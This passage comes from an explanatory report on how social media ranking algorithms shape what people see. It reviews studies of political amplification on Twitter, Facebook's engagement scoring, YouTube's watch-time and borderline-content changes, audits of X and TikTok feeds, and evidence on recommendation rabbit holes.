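| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | No significant difference |

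Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

The result for parties did not hold for individual politicians. Some had an amplification of up to 400% and others fell below zero, but Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's amplification and party. Both results can be true because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10% of users on the chronological feed and 20% on the personalized one, an amplification of 100%. On the chronological feed, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20% of users. If the personalized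 feed shows both of party A's politicians to the same people, A still reaches 20% and its amplification is zero. If it shows party B's politicians to different people, B reaches 40% and its amplification is 100%. The data therefore don't support the claim that Twitter amplified individual right-wing politicians more.

Huszár and colleagues also studied posts that linked to US news articles, and the results depended on whose ratings of the outlets they used. With ratings from AllSides, personalized ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. When they used ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left was amplified noticeably less, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little.

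The experiment could not identify the cause of these results. The personalized feed reordered posts and also inserted some from accounts the user did not follow, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. If one party's posts attract more replies, for example, a system that predicts replies will amplify them even without any information about politics. The treatment also changed over time, because Twitter had used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking.

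Several company departments had to approve the paper, and Twitter could have blocked it. Huszár and colleagues report that no reviewer asked for changes and that the team had written down its hypotheses in advance, though not publicly. Outsiders can't tell from one published paper what other internal studies found.

### What changing some feeds leaves out

Twitter's ranking also affected the control group, because people with chronological feeds followed people with personalized feeds, who reposted what the ranking had shown them. When one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, it is called interference. Huszár and colleagues expect that interference made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the ranking's effect. They did not attempt a statistical correction because the available methods would not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

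Interference is a bigger problem when measuring how a ranking affects creators. Suppose a creator has 100,000 followers, and their angry posts normally reach 20% of them while their calm posts reach 10%. A trial gives 1% of the followers a new feed in which both kinds of post reach 15%. An angry post now reaches 19,950 people and a calm one 10,050. Angry posts still reach almost twice as many people, so the creator has no reason to change, and people in both arms of the trial keep choosing from the same supply of posts.

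Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that mixed results from the Meta and X experiments on political attitudes can coexist with serious risks. A ranking may barely persuade the people who see it over three months, yet over years people who post may learn from it which content spreads. The trials leave out this effect, and the argument can't establish how large it is.

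To measure that effect, a platform could randomize creators instead of viewers. It could, for instance, stop using predicted replies to rank posts by half of its creators, then check whether those creators post fewer provocations. This design has another form of interference, because creators compete for the same attention. Suppose two creators get 100 views each, and a boost for one changes the split to 120 and 80. The difference between them is 40 views, although the boosted creator gained only 20. If the platform boosted both, neither would gain any views.

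Another design randomizes whole communities, such as countries, language groups or clusters of accounts that mostly follow one another. Everyone in a chosen community gets the new ranking, so creators with a mainly local audience face a real change in incentives. The estimates are less precise, because a trial with 2 million people in forty communities has only forty units to compare, and one election or scandal can distort the results in any of them. Posts also cross community borders, and the trial has to last long enough for creators to notice the change and adapt.

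### Who can get the data in 2026

Only a platform can run most of these larger experiments, and outsiders have also lost access to data. Boutopoulou recounts that Twitter withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) adds that X charges high fees for data access and that TikTok's research interface is incomplete and buggy.

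Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), or ask a national regulator under Article 40(4) to vet them for access to other data the platform holds.

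Both routes have been difficult. The Commission has fined X partly for obstructing access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* reports that the decision bars platforms from restricting this research through access costs or rejecting people only because they have no institutional affiliation.

Goanta and Iamnitchi were part of a team that applied through the vetted route on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team could not prove that they qualified as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's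 lawyers and security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researchers' access to data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), his notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

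The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. An expert taskforce concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026). A 2025 law allows the government to create a system of researcher access. The taskforce proposes an independent body to handle platform data, along with clearer rules for data donation and scraping, the automated copying of public pages.

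Bruns notes that researchers have also asked for records of the platforms' own A/B tests. These may be more useful for studying feedback loops than any amount of ordinary logs, because the platform has already done the random assignment. But they would cover only the rankings the company chose to test.

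## Does ranking by engagement give people what they want?

Measures of diversity, concentration and amplification describe a feed but don't show whether its user is happy with it. A feed of nothing but chess openings has no diversity, but a chess player may love it. Platforms that rank by engagement rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The main alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked.

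### The case for trusting behaviour

Platforms have far more behavioural data than survey answers. In a 2021 post about its recommendations, YouTube wrote that its system learns from more than 80 billion signals. Few viewers fill in its surveys, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour.

Behaviour is also up to date. If someone swaps poker for running, what she watches will show it within a day or two, while the survey she filled in last month still lists poker. Behaviour also takes more effort to fake. People like to look serious, even to themselves, and can easily tick a box asking for more lectures, but watching a forty-minute lecture takes forty minutes. Click farms do fake engagement, but ordinary users have little reason to sit through videos they dislike.

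Poor material can also reduce a platform's engagement over time, which gives the platform a reason to remove it. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with a feed without those limits. In a Facebook experiment, interactions also rose after the company showed fewer borderline videos.

### When impulse and judgement conflict

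The usual objection is that people often do things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that the host would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely guess that the guest wanted more.

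Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. The user sees one item after another. While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth v̄ to it on average, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call this appeal to system 1 moreishness.

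A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring system 2 nothing and cost it W each. Adding the phases together gives:

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

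If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when v̄ is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

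A platform that measures only session length can hardly tell the second feed from the fourth, although one is worth twenty times as much to the user as the other. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the feed with the highest engagement gives the user a benefit of exactly zero.

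The platform in this model has no profit motive and tries to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as proof of what they want, and a charity that re-ranked the same feed by engagement would make the same mistake.

More moreish content isn't always worse for the user, since the things that hook people may also be good. Suppose that raising p from 0 to 1 would also raise v̄ steadily from 2 to 2.4. The user's benefit then grows from 10 to 11 as p rises to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches 0.5, and session length alone doesn't show where that turning point is.

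The model treats system 2's preferences as the real ones. This assumption is easy to accept for someone who wants to be asleep by midnight and is still scrolling at two. It is less obvious for a tired nurse who planned to read a novel but watched an hour of silly clips, because her plan may reflect what she thinks she ought to enjoy. Return visits offer a partial check, since in the model system 2 decides whether to open the app. But they show only that the benefit hasn't fallen below zero. The user with the very moreish feed keeps coming back even though she gets a tenth of the benefit that the original feed gave her.

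### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube has replaced one measure of engagement because it rewarded the wrong videos. The old measure counted every click as a success, whether or not the person then watched the video, so YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. The company gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and keeps finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

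In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and it announced the same change for search that October. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that the system would now favour videos that increased viewing across the whole session, including viewing of later videos. YouTube reasoned that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier". Views immediately fell by 20%, and total watch time rose.

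The change dealt with misleading thumbnails, which earn a click but few minutes of viewing. But time spent across a session is almost the same as session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, so it can't distinguish a satisfying evening from a regretted one. YouTube later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", citing an employee who had stayed up late watching random videos. It now also uses surveys to estimate which viewing people considered worthwhile. The company doesn't rely on satisfaction alone, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

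### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known ranking change also began as an attempt to find a better measure. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would give priority to posts that start conversations between people. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

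Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that Facebook had another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. Under the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), Facebook gave points to each interaction and ranked the feed to produce as many points as possible.

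Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Hagey and Horwitz list some replies to event invitations at 5 points and others at 30, while Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists them at 15. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger still earned 9 points.

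Facebook based these numbers partly on stated preferences, surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments on how many more posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments, which measured the benefit to Facebook's supply of posts. The researcher Jenna Burrell objected that the documents mention no questions about the content of the posts or comments. This matters because a text comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. That definition would include "You should be ashamed of yourself" but not "Congratulations!"

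By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Publishers and political parties complained too. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One such post, a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative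 from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. But Facebook's researchers found related patterns in their own data. In November 2018 they reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story can attract both. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured.

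Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system expected to collect comments and shares as successive users reshared them. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging the change by the same measure that had caused the problem.

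### The angry reaction

A click can badly misrepresent what a person wants. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking gave every reaction emoji, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something. Anyone who did so was unknowingly telling Facebook to show them more posts like it.

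Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have earned only about 3% as many points as the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts. Facebook's analysts had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for how much this content declined, but this is still stronger evidence than the complaints because it concerns the measured effect of a specific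 change. If activity really stayed level, the weight on anger had been making feeds worse without increasing engagement.

Facebook replied that MSI was not a "sea change", since its ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that the company employs a team to limit the damage. Stone's point is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for political division in general, but it doesn't address the users who said in Facebook's own surveys that their feeds had got worse.

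### Asking people about each post

The Facebook documents are fragments that a whistleblower selected. The best source for a planned comparison of engagement with stated preference is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while the researchers separately retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting how angry each author seemed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

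The table shows how tweets from the engagement timeline differed from those in the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement timeline was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. For a gap of 0.06 SD, the figure would be 52%. Tweets in the engagement timeline also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged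 the tweets' content.

So Twitter's ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but less of it in politics. The overall gain is small for such a sophisticated system, given that a chronological feed doesn't try to choose good posts. Twitter's internal trials had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to how much they valued the political tweets. The engagement timeline increased anger, but as Milli and colleagues had predicted, it also made readers feel slightly happier, by 0.12 SD.

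They then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, and it made readers happier. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It also contained less abuse of the reader's own party and about as much abuse of the opposing one. Even when people consider what they want to see, they seem to prefer hearing from their own side.

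Readers could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, instead of at random, readers saw much less of that hostility and no more from their own side than before. Polite tweets from political opponents were probably scarce among the twenty tweets, because engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform could choose from thousands of posts and might find more polite ones. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment.

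### Stated values and replies on X

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the population. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers could then see which values made X more likely to promote a post from a followed account into the "For You" feed.

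To measure the match, the researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values' ranking in the posts or in X's promotion of them. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30 on average, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that X amplified scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication, the scores were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

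Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the reason. Posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, scoring between 0.22 and 0.41 for both parties, but posts they replied to scored only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given them far more weight than likes. If a Democrat replies to a conservative post to argue with it, the system may learn to show her more conservative posts, which give her more to argue with.

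That loop is plausible, but the study did not test it. Epstein stressed to Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the design was observational, and he did not want to guess why the parties differed. The data on replies are also thin. The researchers had 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people, and about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. The study does not support the claim, in the summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that people engage more with content they disagree with, because most engagement consisted of likes and reposts, which fitted people's values.

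A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than a direct answer about a post. Someone who cares about nature may want to read about an oil company's plans, even in a post that expresses no concern for nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. On average, the resulting ranking agreed with the engagement ranking about which of two posts should come first only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This result shows that the choice of goal greatly changes a feed, but it doesn't show which feed people would be happier with after a month.

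### How much X counts a reply

The explanation based on replies depends on weights that X has changed several times. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported just after X first released its code in 2023 that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, or 54 likes. X soon halved the reply weight, according to a list in Social Media Today. In January 2026 X released new code, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). Glitchwire noted that the May 2026 version still left out the exact weights. X restored them in August, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) gives the full list.

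| Predicted action | 2023, after the update | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |

By a rough calculation, the cut could reduce replies' share of the score from about two thirds with the 2023 weights to about 42% with the August 2026 weights. This assumes that 6.8 of every 100 predicted engagements are replies, as in Epstein and colleagues' data, and that the rest are likes. With the 2023 weights, those replies contribute 92 points and the likes 47. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds between the two releases, so the weights in force at the time may have differed from both.

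Comparing weights across releases is of limited use, because a weight partly compensates for how rare an action is and doesn't show what the prediction model has learned. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that any political preferences in the 2026 system would be in the trained model, where readers of the code can't see them.

JOPR also reports a large exception to the cut. If the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, making it 20. Facebook's 2018 multipliers similarly favoured comments between people who were close. Both formulas give a friend's hostile reply the same weight as a congratulatory one.

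## Do recommendations narrow what people see or lead them to extreme material?

A feed can become more extreme without becoming narrower. Someone who follows recommendations from gardening videos to vaccine conspiracy theories sees a wider range of subjects than before. Researchers therefore measure narrowing and extremity separately, and both results depend heavily on what they compare the feed with.

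### Films, shops and music

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) notes that people tend to consume narrower content over time even without recommendations. Researchers who only observe that users' choices become less varied may therefore blame the recommender for a change that would have happened anyway.

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) compared users of the film website MovieLens who watched the films it recommended with users who did not. The study used the tags users had attached to films to measure how similar the films were, and compared the start of people's rating histories with the end. The site's recommendations became slightly less varied over time. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations, and those users gave the films higher ratings. The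 research group, GroupLens, headlined its own summary *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. That may overstate the effect of the recommendations, because users decided for themselves whether to follow them. A curious person may be more willing to try a suggested film and also less likely to keep watching one genre.

Studies of shops and music services have found opposite effects on the diversity of what individuals consume. In their review of earlier work, Barlacchi and colleagues cite Lee and Hosanagar (2018) for the diversity paradox, in which individual customers' purchases become more diverse while purchases across all customers become less diverse. They also cite two 2020 papers, by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues, in which recommendations reduced the diversity of people's music listening. The difference may arise because a shop's recommendation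 can add to the purchases a customer had already planned, while a recommended song usually replaces another song.

Recommendations can narrow what each person listens to while spreading a music service's plays across more songs. Suppose ten listeners each play the same five hits and five songs from a favourite genre, which is different for each listener. If recommendations lead them to replace the hits with five more songs from their own genres, each person's listening becomes narrower. But the hits, which had half of all plays, now have none, and the plays are spread over 100 songs instead of 55.

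### Political recommendations

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts on 100 political videos each, all with a similar slant. They estimated a video's slant from which well-known partisans the Twitter users who shared it followed. When an account had watched only very right-wing videos, the top recommendation on its homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time, compared with a 58% match for very left-wing accounts. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 48% and 33.6%.

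Those homepages were much more one-sided than a centrist account's homepage, but much more varied than the accounts' own viewing, which was entirely one-sided. Whether YouTube was narrowing these feeds therefore depends on whether they are compared with other people's recommendations or with what the user had been watching.

People with strong views don't always have narrow media diets. Stray and colleagues cite a finding that people who had visited white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to visit the *New York Times* website within a given month. But they may have read only the articles that suited them, or followed a link from a post mocking the newspaper. Counting sources can therefore overstate the variety of views that someone takes seriously.

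TikTok gives users less control over their feeds, because its "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 completed week-long runs with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then played TikTok's recommendations for six days. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Democratic accounts received attacks on their own party at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

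The imbalance remained after the researchers accounted for likes, comments and other visible engagement, but they could not tell whether TikTok's ranking or the supply of videos caused it. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the unique videos recommended. The Democratic accounts' feeds would score as more balanced on a simple measure of diversity, but seeing clips that attack one's own party is a poor substitute for hearing the other side's case.

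The study offers little support for the idea that feeds become steadily more political as people watch. Within each run, political content jumped after the training day and then declined, but stayed well above the level on untrained accounts. Feeds became more partisan between April and November 2024, but the researchers opened new accounts every week, so this rise can't come from a feedback loop within any one account. It may reflect the approaching election, which could have changed what people posted and watched, or a change in TikTok's ranking.

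The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* suggest that one-sided recommendations during a short session on YouTube do little to change people's politics.

### The origins of the YouTube dispute

The debate over whether recommendations lead people to extreme material has centred on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that it might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century, and journalists described people who had drifted into the far right while watching it. These cases show that this can happen, but a platform with about two billion users would probably produce some even if they were rare.

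Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for a larger pattern in 72 million comments on 349 channels. They sorted political channels into three groups:

- the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ
- the alt-lite, who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them
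- the alt-right, who support ideas such as a white ethnostate

Of the people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in 2017 and could be tracked, about 12% commented on at least one alt-right video the next year, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos.

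This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show why. The hosts of these channels interviewed and debated one another, so a viewer could discover a more extreme channel through a guest on a milder one. Other viewers may have followed a link from a friend or searched for the channel.

When the researchers examined more than two million recommendations directly, they found a much weaker connection. They simulated viewers who started at an alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations. About 4% of those who followed YouTube's channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel. Among those who followed its video recommendations, about 0.05% did, even though this calculation left out recommendations to channels outside the study. But the recommendations were not personalized, so someone who had already watched similar videos might have seen more.

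A later review, *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, concludes that the recommender can "facilitate pathways to problematic content". That wording fits the evidence well because recommendations can lead to such content even if very few people follow them.

### YouTube's changes in 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and false claims about the 9/11 attacks. It said the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos stayed available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

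To identify borderline content and harmful misinformation, YouTube has up to nine outside evaluators judge each video in a sample, then uses their judgements to train models that assess the rest. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported in June 2019 that US views of this content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. By December, the company had made over 30 changes to reduce these recommendations. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% fall in US watch time of this content, counting only recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

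The 70% cut applied only to viewing that came from recommendations to non-subscribers, so total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen by less. If those recommendations had supplied 40 of every 100 hours that people spent on borderline videos, the cut would have removed 28 hours and left 72. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and measured the result itself.

### Who watches extreme channels

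Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In a typical month, only about 0.05% of them mostly watched far-right channels. This group did not grow over the period, but far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

If recommendations were drawing people to far-right videos, views of those videos should follow other YouTube videos unusually often. About 36% of far-right views did, compared with 40% of views of left-leaning channels. Another 41% of far-right views came directly from other websites. These figures only roughly measure the recommender's influence, because viewers can move between videos without using a recommendation, and videos playing in background tabs can hide a recommendation's effect.

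If recommendations lead viewers to far-right videos, those videos should also become more common later in a session, after the recommender has had more chances to suggest them. In sessions of 20 or more videos, they were slightly more common near the start. This test would miss a change over many short visits, and 80% of sessions had only one video. The far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. That suggests an existing interest, but the data can't show when it began.

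The browsing records did not include the recommendations that people ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) collected these through a browser extension that 1,181 Americans agreed to install in the second half of 2020. The extension recorded which videos they watched and what YouTube recommended beside each one.

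The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative category is broad, and Joe Rogan's podcast alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative channels. About 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% watched any extremist one. People who already subscribed to a channel of the same type accounted for 93% of the alternative views and 85% of the extremist views.

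Many of these viewers had held hostile attitudes for years. Most participants had answered questions in 2018 about resentment towards women and Black Americans. The researchers' model predicted that a typical person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, compared with 383 minutes for a typical person with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues also gave the rabbit hole a precise definition by adding four conditions one at a time:

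| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel. These events were rare, but 3% of a hundred million users would be three million people.

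The definition may also miss people whom recommendations drew in earlier. If a recommendation introduced a man to an extremist channel in 2018 and he subscribed, his viewing in 2020 would count as that of a committed subscriber. Chen and colleagues accept that YouTube may have radicalized susceptible viewers before the 2019 changes, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

### What happens to someone who keeps clicking

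Haroon and colleagues tested the recommender with trained accounts, without waiting for people to choose extreme videos. Each account started with a political video and then followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. On a scale from −1 for very left-wing to +1 for very right-wing, the scores of the very right-wing videos that right-wing accounts watched moved only from 0.77 to 0.79. The equivalent change on the left was from −0.75 to −0.79.

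*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported shifts from 0.78 to 0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". In the published version, the researchers found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

The share of recommendations that were for channels earlier researchers had labelled problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. Even a low rate per recommendation can affect this many accounts over many steps. If every recommendation had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, 33% of accounts would meet at least one in 20 steps. The label also covered very different material, including socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

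Audits have reached opposite conclusions about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. Haroon and colleagues found that browsers trained on an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit using 360 bots, found the opposite. Those bots had their own Google accounts, while Haroon and colleagues' browsers were not logged in. YouTube matches recommendations to viewing history differently for logged-in users, which could affect the results, but neither audit shows that this explains the disagreement.

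### Separating a viewer's choices from the algorithm's

If a bot trained on a far-right user's history receives far-right recommendations, that alone doesn't show that YouTube makes the user's viewing more extreme, because the user might have watched even more extreme videos without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference between viewing with and without recommendations.

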